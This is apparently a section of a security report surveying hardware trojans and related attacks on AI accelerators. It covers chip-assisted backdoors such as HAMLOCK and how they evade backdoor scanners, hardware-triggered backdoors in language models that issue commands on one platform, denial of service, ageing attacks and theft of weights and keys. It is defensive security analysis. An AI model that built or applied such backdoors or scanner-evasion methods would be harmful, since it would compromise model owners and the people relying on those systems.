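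A trojan could also have trouble recognising the right weights, because the prototype identifies them by their address in memory. In a car, the same compiled network may stay at the same addresses for years, but a cloud server loads one model after another and may put each in a different place. The researchers suggest that a trojan could check the leading bits of the weights instead, but they didn't build this version. They also used an accelerator with a single data port to avoid coordinating several streams of weights. A faster chip with several streams would need a more complicated trojan, and its designers may have left less slack in the timing.

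Recent TPUs differ even more from what the experiment tested. They use several number formats, and the large models they run are often spread over many chips, so the attacker would have to program the chips that receive the right part of the model. Nobody knows how many weights a trojan would have to replace to make a language model misbehave in a chosen way. Replacing thirty was enough for a network that chooses between 43 traffic signs, but that result is weak evidence about a network that writes text.

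The claim is therefore plausible for a chip like the first TPU running a small classifier, provided the attacker has also built in a way to load the weights. It is a guess for current TPUs. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) studies tampering in systolic arrays, the type of grid that TPUs use, but its trojan makes the circuits age faster and does not change the weights.

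### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

A trojan that holds replacement weights has to carry out the whole attack in hardware. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) moves most of the attack into the model. It alters the model slightly so that one to three neurons produce unusually high values when a trigger pattern is present. On its own, the altered model still gives the right answer. A small circuit in the chip monitors those neurons and, when their values are high, raises the logit of the attacker's chosen answer.

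Suppose a picture of a stop sign gives logits of 9 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 2 for "right of way". On an unaltered chip, the network answers "stop" whether or not the picture contains the trigger pattern. If the altered chip detects the pattern, it adds 10 to the last logit, raising it to 12, and the network answers "right of way".

The watching circuit can be tiny because it needs to read only part of each number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2² and 96 is 1.5 × 2⁶, so only their exponents differ. The circuit can detect an unusually large value by comparing its exponent with a limit. The simplest version reads only the sign.

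When Amgain and colleagues backdoored a model in the usual way, no single neuron clearly separated pictures with the pattern from pictures without it, so a circuit would have had to watch many neurons. They also argue that earlier designs leave too much of the work to hardware. Clements and Lao proposed recognising a chosen picture by its internal values, which takes many comparisons. Hu-Fu, another design from 2018, reserved part of the network for the malicious behaviour and needed someone to switch it on through a physical wire.

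HAMLOCK assumes that the company making the chip also receives the customer's model, which is common for small devices built around one network. The attacker may have altered the model before the customer downloaded it. If the customer trained the model instead, the company changes a few weights while preparing it for the chip. If the accelerator can run several networks, the company's own compiler has to send the chosen neurons to the part of the chip with the trojan. The paper does not cover general-purpose GPUs or processors.

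The researchers used a 3-by-3-pixel square as the pattern and tested it on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The table shows how often a marked image produced the attacker's answer.

| Pictures | Network | Altered chip, one neuron | Altered chip, three neurons | Model without the altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
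| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 100% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 96.0% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.1% |

The single neuron sits in the first layer, where it receives the pixels directly and can respond to the square alone. An inspector who examined that layer closely might find it, so the researchers also tried three neurons in randomly chosen layers. Deeper neurons receive the square mixed with the rest of the picture, so the signal is less reliable. The largest drop in accuracy on unmarked pictures was 2.8 percentage points, on ImageNet.

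The chip can also combine trigger conditions. In a small experiment with two squares in different corners, neither square alone had any effect, but the two together triggered the trojan every time. The researchers also describe a counter that could keep the trojan inactive until a car had driven a certain distance, but they did not test this on a car.

None of these results come from a finished chip. Amgain and colleagues synthesised the trojan for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process from the late 2000s, which means that design software translated it into logic gates and estimated their size and power use. The trojan enlarged the three accelerator designs by at most 0.10%. It raised power use by up to 3.39% in the smallest design and by 0.05% or less in the other two. The researchers call the trojan undetectable because these increases are so small, but they ran no hardware detection tests.

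### What backdoor scanners found

Amgain and colleagues tested several programs that look for backdoors in models. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the same wrong answer to many different pictures. The HAMLOCK model answers correctly even when its trigger pattern is present, so Neural Cleanse cannot find such a pattern. MNTD trains a second network to recognise tampered models. Neither program flagged the HAMLOCK model in any trial.

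Both programs also missed DFBA, a software-only backdoor used for comparison. Their failure shows that the two scanners are weak, but it is little evidence that moving part of a backdoor into hardware has a benefit.

The better evidence comes from IBD-PSC and TED, two programs that use the model's internals to try to detect marked pictures as the network processes them. A score of 1 means they separate marked pictures from clean ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA, and between 0.47 and 0.51 against the HAMLOCK model running without the altered chip. Both backdoors used a simple square as the mark, so splitting the backdoor between model and chip clearly helped HAMLOCK avoid detection here.

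A customer could also test the finished device, where the wrong answers do appear. The researchers tried this with STRIP and BBCaL, programs that need only a system's inputs and outputs. The programs scored between 0.37 and 0.60, so they still couldn't reliably tell marked pictures from clean ones. But they did about as badly against DFBA, so these tests don't show that a device with a HAMLOCK trojan is harder to check from the outside than one with an ordinary backdoor.

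Attempts to clean the model failed too. After further training, the single-neuron attack still had a success rate of 100% and the three-neuron attack about 90% or more, even when the researchers gave the defender examples of marked pictures. The model already classified those pictures correctly, so the training had no error to correct. Pruning, which deletes neurons that seem to do nothing, would have removed the basic single-neuron attack, so the researchers had to adjust it to survive.

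HAMLOCK still leaves more evidence in the model than the weight swapping in the Xilinx experiment, where the stored model was identical to the owner's original. With HAMLOCK, someone who had trained a model and could read it back from the finished device would find a few changed weights. Amgain and colleagues consider reading it back practically impossible, partly because FPGA makers encrypt their bitstreams. A customer who downloaded an already altered model would have no clean original to compare it with.

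### From image classifiers to language models

The HAMLOCK experiments covered only image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method of watching neurons to carry over to language models, though the payload may have to differ. Bhunia told the online security magazine Help Net Security that the group was already working on attacks on language models (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*).

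The payload is the difficult part because a language model writes text one token at a time, with a new set of logits for each token. A chip that always raised the same logit would tend to make the model repeat the same word. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (November 2026) also points out that a fixed addition to the logits cannot make a language model behave in a chosen way. The chip could instead add a long list of numbers inside the model to steer what it writes, but storing that list would make the trojan considerably larger.

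The paper also demonstrates a trigger that appears in the model's own output. The trojan acts only while the model is writing, so the same words in a user's question don't set it off. Screening users' questions for suspicious phrases would therefore miss this trigger.

### Backdoors that work on untampered chips

A model can also behave differently on two chips that nobody has tampered with. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sum that should equal exactly 1. Nvidia's A100 GPU returned about 0.99999994, and the newer H100 returned about 0.99999905.

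Rounding differences between chips almost never change a network's answer, because the highest logit is usually much higher than the next. The attacker therefore alters the model so that two logits are almost exactly equal for one chosen picture, which needs no special pattern. Rounding then determines which logit is higher. Further small changes to the model enlarge the difference between the chips until one gives the right answer and the other gives a wrong one.

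Möller and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers and five Nvidia GPU set-ups, with 100 attempts for each pair of set-ups. For nearly every pair, at least about 94% of attempts succeeded. The exception was an A100 paired with a virtual partition of the same chip. Their results on one of the classifiers were identical to the last bit, so there was no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

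An attacker could use this against a company that develops its software on one type of GPU and runs it on another. The error would occur in deployment, but engineers who tried to reproduce it on their own machines would see the correct answer. A hardware trojan can cause the same confusion, but here the malicious change is only in the model, and the chips are as Nvidia designed them.

The method is also much more limited than a trojan, because each backdoor works only for a particular picture that the attacker has chosen in advance. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four pictures in one model, but the attack was ineffective with more. After a single step of further training on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked, whereas the HAMLOCK attack kept working after much more training.

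In *FloatDoor* (June 2026), Loose, Mächtle and colleagues removed the restriction to chosen inputs. They added two small sets of weights to Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba. One set amplifies the rounding differences into a clear signal inside the model, and the other changes what the model writes based on that signal. Given identical requests, the altered model was three times as likely to write code with a security flaw on the target platform as on another.

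In one experiment in this work, the model had to produce a different invisible marker depending on whether it was running on a Google TPU, an Nvidia GPU or an Amazon processor. The TPUs were unmodified, so the experiment is evidence about models that react to TPUs, not about tampering with the chips.

The security company CertiK demonstrated a similar backdoor, Weight2Shell, in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the company loaded the same altered Qwen model onto a MacBook and a server with an A100, and typed "hello Mr Andersen" into both. The model returned a polite greeting on the server, but on the MacBook it issued a command that opened the Calculator app.

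This backdoor depends on extremely small numbers, which some systems keep and others round to zero. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the server gave 2⁻¹²⁹ and the Mac gave 0. CertiK trained the model so that one of its internal switches depended on such a number. The number suppressed the command on the server, but the Mac rounded it to zero, so the model issued the command. The command could open an app only because the model was connected to Codex, a program that lets a model operate a computer. An agent with wider permissions could have run something more harmful.

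## Denial of service: stopping, degrading or wearing out the accelerator

An attacker who does not need a particular wrong answer can make the accelerator useless instead. The chip might halt, slow down, run at full speed but give answers too poor to use, or wear out years early.

The evidence for these four outcomes is uneven. Researchers have used trojans to ruin the outputs of several working FPGA accelerators. They have also crashed an accelerator, but using malicious circuitry placed next to it rather than a trojan. Early wear caused by tampering with an AI accelerator has been shown only in simulation. The evidence that a trojan could merely slow an accelerator down rests mostly on what trojans could do in any chip.

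### Halting the chip

A kill switch is a trojan whose payload shuts the chip down. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) distinguishes it from a hardware backdoor, which lets in an intruder who then does the damage. *Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a narrower definition, in which a kill switch instantly destroys the chip, so the owner has to replace the machine instead of restarting it.

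The payload can be a single logic gate. In the textbook trojan, an XOR gate corrupts one signal among many, but a gate on a signal that every part of the chip needs, such as the clock, could stop the whole chip. Because this doesn't depend on neural networks, engineers assume that a kill switch would work in an AI accelerator as it would in any other chip. They are probably right, though nobody seems to have published a test. The best-known suspected kill switch, in a radar's microprocessor, is also only an allegation.

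The closest experiment on an AI accelerator is in a master's thesis, *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (Gerber, 2025). Gerber ran YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in pictures, on the Xilinx deep learning processing unit, the accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues had tampered with. The accelerator shared an FPGA with circuits that only wasted power. Gerber hoped that sudden surges in their power demand would pull down the supply voltage and make the accelerator miscalculate, an effect other researchers had achieved.

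Pulsing about 12,000 of the power-wasting circuits together had no effect, but pulsing about 13,000 crashed the board after several seconds, and it stayed down until someone switched it off and on again. The network's answers were bit-for-bit identical to the normal ones right up to the crash. Gerber found that the board's power supply had shut off the main voltage, probably because its protection against unsafe voltages had tripped. A trojan could in principle include such circuits, but they take up a lot of room. The full block of 25,600 used 5% of the FPGA's logic.

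Cloud companies have a similar problem with customers who rent a whole FPGA. La, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures*, loaded a design that demanded 369 watts onto one of Amazon's rented FPGAs, and the machine crashed immediately. Crashed machines stayed unavailable for between about one hour and more than 200 hours. Because the attackers were renting the machines they crashed, the loss fell on Amazon and the next customers who wanted them.

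### Ruining the answers at full speed

In *FINN-Tro* (September 2026), a doctored copy of the FINN compiler inserts the trojan. The attacker alters the step that generates the hardware code and does not need to see the customer's model or training data. The compiler then adds logic to the accelerator's last layer that can change the logits, but it leaves the customer's model file unchanged.

The researchers, at Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences and Arts, tested the trojan on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board with a Xilinx FPGA. They used two networks, one that read MNIST digits and one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. A counter triggered the trojan at the fifth picture, after which it either acted on every fifth picture (periodic mode) or stayed on (persistent mode). One payload forced the answer to class 3, another swapped the logits of two classes, and the third lowered the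 logit of class 3 so that the network rarely chose it. The table shows the accuracy of each version.

| Payload | Digits, periodic | Digits, persistent | Photographs, periodic | Photographs, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Force class 3 | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Suppress class 3 | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

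Both collections have ten classes of roughly equal size, so a network that always answers "3" is right about 10% of the time. That explains the worst results. The periodic results follow from the same fact. Four answers in five are as good as before, and the fifth is right about 10% of the time:

expected accuracy = 4/5 × 92.96% + 1/5 × 10% ≈ 76.4%

The measured figure for the digits was 76.20%. For the photographs, the same calculation gives 69.4%, against a measured 69.80%. It also predicts the periodic results of the other payloads to within half a percentage point when the 10% is replaced with each payload's persistent accuracy. The trojan therefore seems to have changed only the answers its counter selected. An attacker can also make the trojan harder to notice by having it do less damage. Forcing one answer in a hundred would lower the digit reader's accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage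 points.

The trojan hardly changed the accelerator's speed. In persistent mode with forced answers, the digit reader processed 736,360 pictures a second instead of 737,655, and the slowest altered version lost only 3.5%. An operator who monitored throughput alone would probably think the chip was healthy. The trojan enlarged the digit reader by up to 6.71%, measured in lookup tables (the small blocks that make up an FPGA's logic), and the larger photograph network by up to 2.50%. Most altered designs had slightly lower power figures than the clean ones, so the differences are probably noise. FINN's checks missed the trojan because they try a single input and then start over, so the counter never gets far enough to trigger it.

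Persistent mode is effective but easy to notice, since accuracy collapses from one picture to the next. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, a paper by Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues for the 2026 chip-design conference ISQED, describes six trojans that degrade accuracy gradually by tampering with the weights. The researchers first estimated how much a slight change in each weight would increase the network's error (the partial derivative of the error with respect to that weight). A few weights matter far more than the rest, and a designer can also use these estimates to decide which ones to protect.

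The trojans ran on a Zybo Z7-20, another small FPGA board, with the digit-reading network LeNet-5. The lowest accuracy was 15.2%, and the largest drop was 83.6 percentage points. The trojans needed at most 136 extra lookup tables (about 0.30% more logic) and less than 0.025 watts. LeNet-5 is tiny by current standards, so these results alone are weak evidence of how a large model would degrade.

The damage also depends on how the trojan changes each weight. In *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) changed only five to seven weights in each network. Setting them to zero cut accuracy by 26.7% on average, while reversing their signs cut it by 48.1%. The small sum from the start of this subject shows why. With weights 3, −1 and 4 and inputs 2, 5 and 1, the total was 5. Setting the first weight to 0 lowers the total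 to −1, while reversing its sign to −3 lowers it to −7, twice as far from the correct value.

A trojan can also make a network misclassify its inputs by disrupting a single neuron. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports a test on an FPGA accelerator for a spiking network, in which neurons exchange pulses instead of ordinary numbers. The network recognised the four suits of playing cards with 85% accuracy. Once an input had triggered the trojan, one neuron in the first layer fired excessively and the network classified every input as "Hearts". The trojan added 62 lookup tables to the original 44,704, an increase of 0.14%, and raised power use by 0.001 watts.

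### Wearing the chip out

All transistors slow down with use. In one common form of ageing, a PMOS transistor degrades while its input is 0 because electric charge gets trapped in and around its insulating layer. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch and switches more slowly. Chip designers allow for this with a guard band, which is spare time in each clock cycle to cover the slowing they expect over the chip's life.

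Masoud Heidary and Biresh Kumar Joardar of the University of Houston found a way to use up the guard band early without adding any gates. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* explains that the multipliers in a systolic array contain many full adders, small circuits that add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect the total, so an attacker can swap an adder's input wires without changing any result. But the swap changes which transistors receive which bits. If one of the inputs is 0 much more often than the others, the transistors connected to it age faster.

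An unfavourable arrangement concentrates the wear on a few transistors. A signal has to pass through a chain of adders before the multiplier's result is ready, so a few slow transistors can delay the whole calculation. When the chip is new, the delay fits within the guard band. Years later, some results arrive after the clock cycle has ended, and the chip passes on a wrong number. The tampering has no trigger circuit, and the errors start once wear has slowed the transistors enough.

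After four years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for image classifiers, 26% for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. All of these figures come from simulation, not from tests on a physical chip. Heidary and Joardar modelled the circuits in a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, calculated their ageing with a standard formula and varied the transistors at random to imitate the imperfections of real production. They then estimated how the late results would affect each network.

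The transformer's smaller loss is not very reassuring, because its task was to classify sentences as positive or negative. Guessing gets half of those right, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The researchers expect larger losses on harder language tasks. They also assumed a fixed guard band equal to four years of the worst natural ageing. A chip that measured its own delays and adjusted its voltage or clock might keep working for longer, but it would use more power or run more slowly.

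Ageing is also the best-documented way tampering could slow an AI accelerator. *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, an earlier paper by Heidary and Joardar, puts the increase in execution time at 11% after one month, 37% after a year and 72% after four years. If the clock keeps its original speed, the chip makes errors, and the paper gives an average accuracy loss of 66% after four years. The owner can keep the answers correct by slowing the clock enough for every calculation to finish, but a 72% longer cycle cuts the chip's throughput to 58% of its original level.

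A trojan could slow a chip more directly by making it wait, but no one seems to have published measurements of a trojan built to do this in an AI chip.

Cruder sabotage, such as thinning a wire so that it fails under heavy load, can also shorten a chip's life. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls these changes parametric trojans. An accelerator in a data centre may spend most of its life under heavy load, so the fault could appear sooner than it would in a laptop chip.

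There is some evidence from real chips that deliberate wear can be fast. *How to render cloud FPGAs useless*, a talk published by the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, describes researchers who stressed FPGAs with designs that wasted power. Within a few days, a few of the internal wires were up to 70% slower, enough to make the chip unsafe to rent out. The researchers tried and failed to destroy a chip or cause permanent errors. They wore the chips out through extreme use rather than altered wiring, so their results make rapid ageing more believable but do not confirm the simulated accuracy losses.

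### The same damage without a trojan

An attacker who can run programs on the victim's chip may not need a trojan. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 GPU. Flipping one bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is about what random guessing would achieve with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

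One bit can do this because the GPU stored the model's weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five bits hold the exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates every sum that includes it. When the flip hit a less important part of the number, ResNet50's accuracy barely changed. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar made 50 attempts on each model and reported the worst result. Across five models, however, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy.

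The attack did as much harm as the worst trojans, without access to the chip's design or manufacture. It also shows that a single damaged weight can ruin a network far larger than LeNet-5. But the attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the memory's error correction had to be off. It produced no bit flips on an Nvidia A100 or an RTX 3080. The owner can also undo the damage by reloading the weights, whereas a trojan would corrupt the fresh copy too.

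Nvidia recommends error correction, which fixes single flipped bits, against Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got around it in *GPUThor* by flipping two bits close together, which the A6000 can detect but not repair. Each such error stops every program until someone resets the GPU. The researchers caused about one an hour and calculated that, with a typical data-centre repair time of 0.3 hours, the machine would be out of service 22.7% of the time. Newer server GPUs can often confine an error to the program it affects, and the attack failed on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that the team tested.

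### Sabotage that looks like a fault

The A6000 has a few spare rows in each bank of its memory. When a row has an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces it with a spare. After the ninth such error in one bank, that bank has no spares left, and the GPU sets a flag that makes it eligible for return as a defective product. Lin and colleagues triggered this flag within 18 hours. They worry that customers might abuse the warranty to get a free replacement, but the result also shows that an attack can easily pass for a hardware failure, because the GPU counts malicious and natural errors in the same way.

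A slow loss of accuracy is even easier to blame on ordinary causes, such as ageing chips, memory faults, or customers sending the model pictures unlike those it was trained on. A technician who has to restore service will probably swap the card first and, if that works, may have little reason to investigate. IEEE, the engineers' association, points out in its summary of the work by Grimsholm and colleagues that a slight drift is harder to recognise than a sudden failure because the chip still appears to work.

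With the rewired adders, a diagnosis of wear would be correct. A laboratory that examined the failed multiplier would find slow transistors, as in any old chip, and would have to compare the wiring with the original design to learn why they had aged so fast. Delaying the failure can also help hide its cause. Heidary and Joardar cite an earlier attack on the network that connects the parts of a chip, which aimed to delay failure until the warranty had expired. In their own simulations, accuracy stayed nearly constant for the first years and declined only after the guard band was used up, so a company that replaces its accelerators every two or three years might never notice.

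### What spare chips can and cannot do

Data centre operators expect hardware to fail and keep spares. If one accelerator halts, software moves its work elsewhere, and customers may notice nothing. An attacker who intercepts a single shipment or modifies a single chip will therefore achieve little by making the hardware stop.

A trojan inserted during design or at the foundry is more dangerous because the spare chips carry it too. Suppose a service can run on any one of three chips, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same day is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a shared trojan causes the failures, that chance can be as high as 1%, in which case the extra chips provide no protection. A date-based trigger could make a whole production run fail at once. Buying accelerators from more than one maker would help,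 though it means maintaining software for each.

Training is more fragile than serving finished models, because thousands of chips work in step and one failure can stop them all. If each chip halted once a year, a job on 10,000 chips would stop about 27 times a day. The operators can restart from a saved copy, but they lose the work done since the last save. An attacker might delay a rival's model more with occasional halts, which look like ordinary hardware failures, than with one obvious shutdown.

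Spare chips help with wrong answers only if someone notices the errors. Software that moves work away from failed chips usually checks whether a chip responds, and a FINN-Tro accelerator responds on time. Operators could often expose the periodic trojan by sending the same picture to two chips and comparing the answers. The trojan's counter advances with each picture, so on two chips with different workloads it would usually trigger on different pictures, and the answers would disagree. In persistent mode, the comparison works only until both counters reach their limit, because both chips then answer "3" to every picture.

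Cars and medical devices have much less room for spares. A car might have one accelerator, or two from the same production run, and a halt that a data centre would recover from in seconds could leave the car unable to interpret its camera images.

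## Leaking models, data and keys

A trojan that only copies data can leave an accelerator's outputs and speed unchanged. The owner then has no malfunction to investigate, so the theft can continue for as long as the chip is in use.

### What an attacker might want

The weights are the obvious target, since anyone with a copy can run the model without paying its owner. A copy also makes it easier to find inputs that fool the original. Lee and colleagues say a network's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, is often a trade secret too.

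Users' questions, pictures and documents pass through the chip, and so do the answers, which can be just as private. If a network sorts medical images by disease, someone who sees only the output category learns the patient's diagnosis.

Some accelerators also handle keys. An encryption key decrypts stored models or data in transit. An attestation key signs reports that identify a chip and list its active protections, so a remote customer can check them before sending data. Anyone who steals an attestation key can forge these reports. Most keys are a few hundred bits long, though some newer types are a few kilobytes.

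### Getting at the secret and getting it out

A leak needs access to the secret inside the chip and a route from there to the attacker.

What a trojan can read depends largely on where it sits. An accelerator can't multiply encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt them first, and any circuit placed after that step can read them. *Tessera* (2026) describes a protection scheme for small devices in which the accelerator and the main processor share one memory. The weights stay encrypted in that memory, so someone who taps the memory bus records only encrypted data. The key goes directly from a secure part of the chip to the decryption circuit. A trojan next to that circuit could copy both the weights and the key, but altered circuitry is not among the four types of attack that the paper analyses.

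A secret may also be in memory only briefly. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to gain read access to all of a GPU's memory. The target keys, from an Nvidia encryption library, stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, while copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds. The researchers still recovered the keys by narrowing down where to look, and in another test they read the weights of a running language model. Both thefts used only software on an unaltered GPU.

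The simplest way to leak data is through the accelerator's ordinary outputs. A trojan could switch an output over to secret data, as in the multiplexer example, or hide a few stolen bits in a normal answer. Either way, the attacker has to be able to see the output, perhaps as a customer of the same service. Data left in memory can leak this way even without a trojan. *Tessera* considers an attacker who interrupts the accelerator just after it has decrypted some weights and then runs a task whose results reveal them. Its scheme prevents this by clearing the memory between tasks.

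A trojan could also write the secret to memory outside the chip or send it over a bus. Something else then has to collect it, such as a malicious program on the host or a device on the circuit board.

The remaining ways to leak data are physical. Every chip has side channels, because its power use, timing and radio emissions vary with the data it processes. These accidental signals are usually faint and hard to interpret. A trojan can deliberately produce a much clearer signal, for example by drawing slightly more power to send a 1 than to send a 0. Engineers call this a covert channel. To receive the message, the attacker needs a probe on the power supply, an antenna nearby or a sensor elsewhere on the chip. Timing variations may be detectable from further away, since anyone who sends the accelerator a request can time the response.

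### How long a leak takes

The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the speed of the channel. Suppose a covert channel carries 1,000 bits a second, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. A 256-bit key then leaves in about a quarter of a second. A language model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes far longer:

70,000,000,000 × 8 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 560,000,000 seconds ≈ 17.7 years

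Both the accelerator and the model would be obsolete. The table gives the times for other secrets and faster channels. The small set of extra weights represents what a company might train to adapt a public model to its own purposes.

| Secret | Size | At 1,000 bits a second | At 1 million bits a second | At 1 billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.26 seconds | Under a millisecond | Under a microsecond |
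| Question of 1,000 characters | 8,000 bits | 8 seconds | 8 milliseconds | 8 microseconds |
| 10 million extra weights, 8 bits each | 80 million bits | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 70 billion weights, 8 bits each | 560 billion bits | 17.7 years | 6.5 days | 9 minutes |

A slow channel can therefore leak keys, selected questions and answers, and small models. It can also expose a large model if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights. The attacker then needs only the key, which the channel can leak in a quarter of a second.

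Stealing a large model directly requires a fast link. A data-centre accelerator usually reaches the outside world through its host and the operator's network, where 70 gigabytes of outgoing data may attract attention. A server that runs a language model normally sends out text, and the 70-billion-weight model is as large as about 23 million pages of 3,000 characters (about 24,000 bits) each. Network monitoring is less likely to detect a theft spread over months, and it won't detect a radio signal that never enters the network.

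### Keys stolen from encryption chips

The best evidence that trojans can leak secrets comes from encryption chips. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes a chip with four encryption circuits, each containing a trojan. Two used AES, the most common standard cipher, and two used PRESENT, a cipher for small devices. The researchers designed the chip, then altered the finished layout as a dishonest foundry employee might. They had the altered chip made in a commercial 65-nanometre process.

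After a circuit finishes encrypting, the trojan inside it leaks the key by drawing power at one of four levels. Each level represents two bits, so an observer needs 64 readings for a 128-bit AES key and 40 for an 80-bit PRESENT key. In simulations of the slower AES circuit, the levels were 20, 23, 27 and 32 microwatts. The circuit used about 3,100 microwatts while encrypting, which would obscure these small differences, so the trojan leaks the key only when the circuit is idle.

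All 25 packaged chips worked normally, and the leak succeeded on every chip the researchers tested. Altering the layout to add all four trojans took 71 minutes of computer time, not counting the time an attacker would need to find the encryption circuits in an unfamiliar layout, which Perez and Pagliarini consider very hard to estimate.

A trojan can leak a key without any added logic. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (Ghandali, Moos and colleagues, 2019) describes a trojan in a circuit for the PRESENT cipher. The circuit had a mathematically proven defence against basic power analysis, which works out a key from a chip's power use. The researchers weakened this defence through tiny changes to the transistors. Once someone triggered the trojan, prototype chips made in two manufacturing processes leaked enough through their power use to reveal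 the key.

An accelerator that contains an encryption circuit could leak its key in the same way, but the signal would be harder to read. Data-centre accelerators draw hundreds of watts, so a change of a few microwatts would be lost in the normal fluctuations in power. The attacker would need a much stronger signal, many repetitions or another channel for leaking the key.

### Weights sent over Wi-Fi

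Only one published experiment comes close to a trojan that steals a whole AI model. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) considered a chip that combines an accelerator with a Wi-Fi transmitter, of the kind a camera or other small device might use. Their trojan connects the memory that holds the weights to the transmitter. It runs all the time, sending the complete model over and over.

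Every Wi-Fi transmission opens with a short standard signal that an ordinary receiver uses to lock on and then discards. The trojan slightly weakens some of the frequencies in this signal to encode one byte of the model. The intended receiver still gets its message with no more errors than before, while an eavesdropper with a modified receiver collects the bytes. Wi-Fi typically reaches 30 to 50 metres indoors, so the eavesdropper could sit in a neighbouring office.

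A full-length transmission and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds, so a device that transmits continuously leaks about 3,105 bytes a second, roughly 25 times the rate assumed in the earlier calculation. Barbaza and colleagues calculated the time for each model from its size.

| Model | Task | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | Reading digits | 61 kB | 20 seconds |
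| LeNet-5, 32-bit | Reading digits | 247 kB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finding objects in pictures | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network | Recognising gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying photographs | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

Few devices transmit constantly. A sensor that sent ten messages a second would leak ten bytes a second, so it would take about 25 days to leak MobileNetV3-Large.

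Radio interference also corrupts some of the bits. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and a single copy of each model was as accurate as the original. With the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, which ruined every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5. MobileNetV3-Large began to lose accuracy at an error rate below one in ten million, or fewer than 18 wrong bits in the whole model. Its weights, like those in the GPUHammer attack, are floating-point numbers, which a single wrong exponent bit can ruin.

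The eavesdropper can correct most errors by collecting several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability *p* = 0.0007, and the errors are independent, a vote among three copies fails only when at least two are wrong:

chance of failure ≈ 3*p*² ≈ 0.0000015

Nine copies brought the error rate below one in 100 million, low enough for all the models. For MobileNetV3-Large, nine copies would take nearly 18 hours of constant transmission.

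Barbaza and colleagues tested the radio link on two programmable radio boards, one as the victim and the other as the eavesdropper. The victim's board had no room for an accelerator, so they left it out and supplied the weights from outside. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the trojan can send weights out by radio, but it did not test whether the trojan can get them from inside a working accelerator. The trojan added about 1% to the logic on the victim's board, not counting a connection to a real accelerator's memory.

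The researchers argue that the attack would work with any accelerator because all of them keep weights in on-chip memory. That is reasonable for a small model that fits entirely in that memory. A TPU running a large model loads the weights in pieces, so a trojan would have to copy each piece as it passed or keep track of which ones it had already sent. A server chip also has no Wi-Fi transmitter. Even if it had one, sending the 70-billion-weight model would take about 261 days at this speed.

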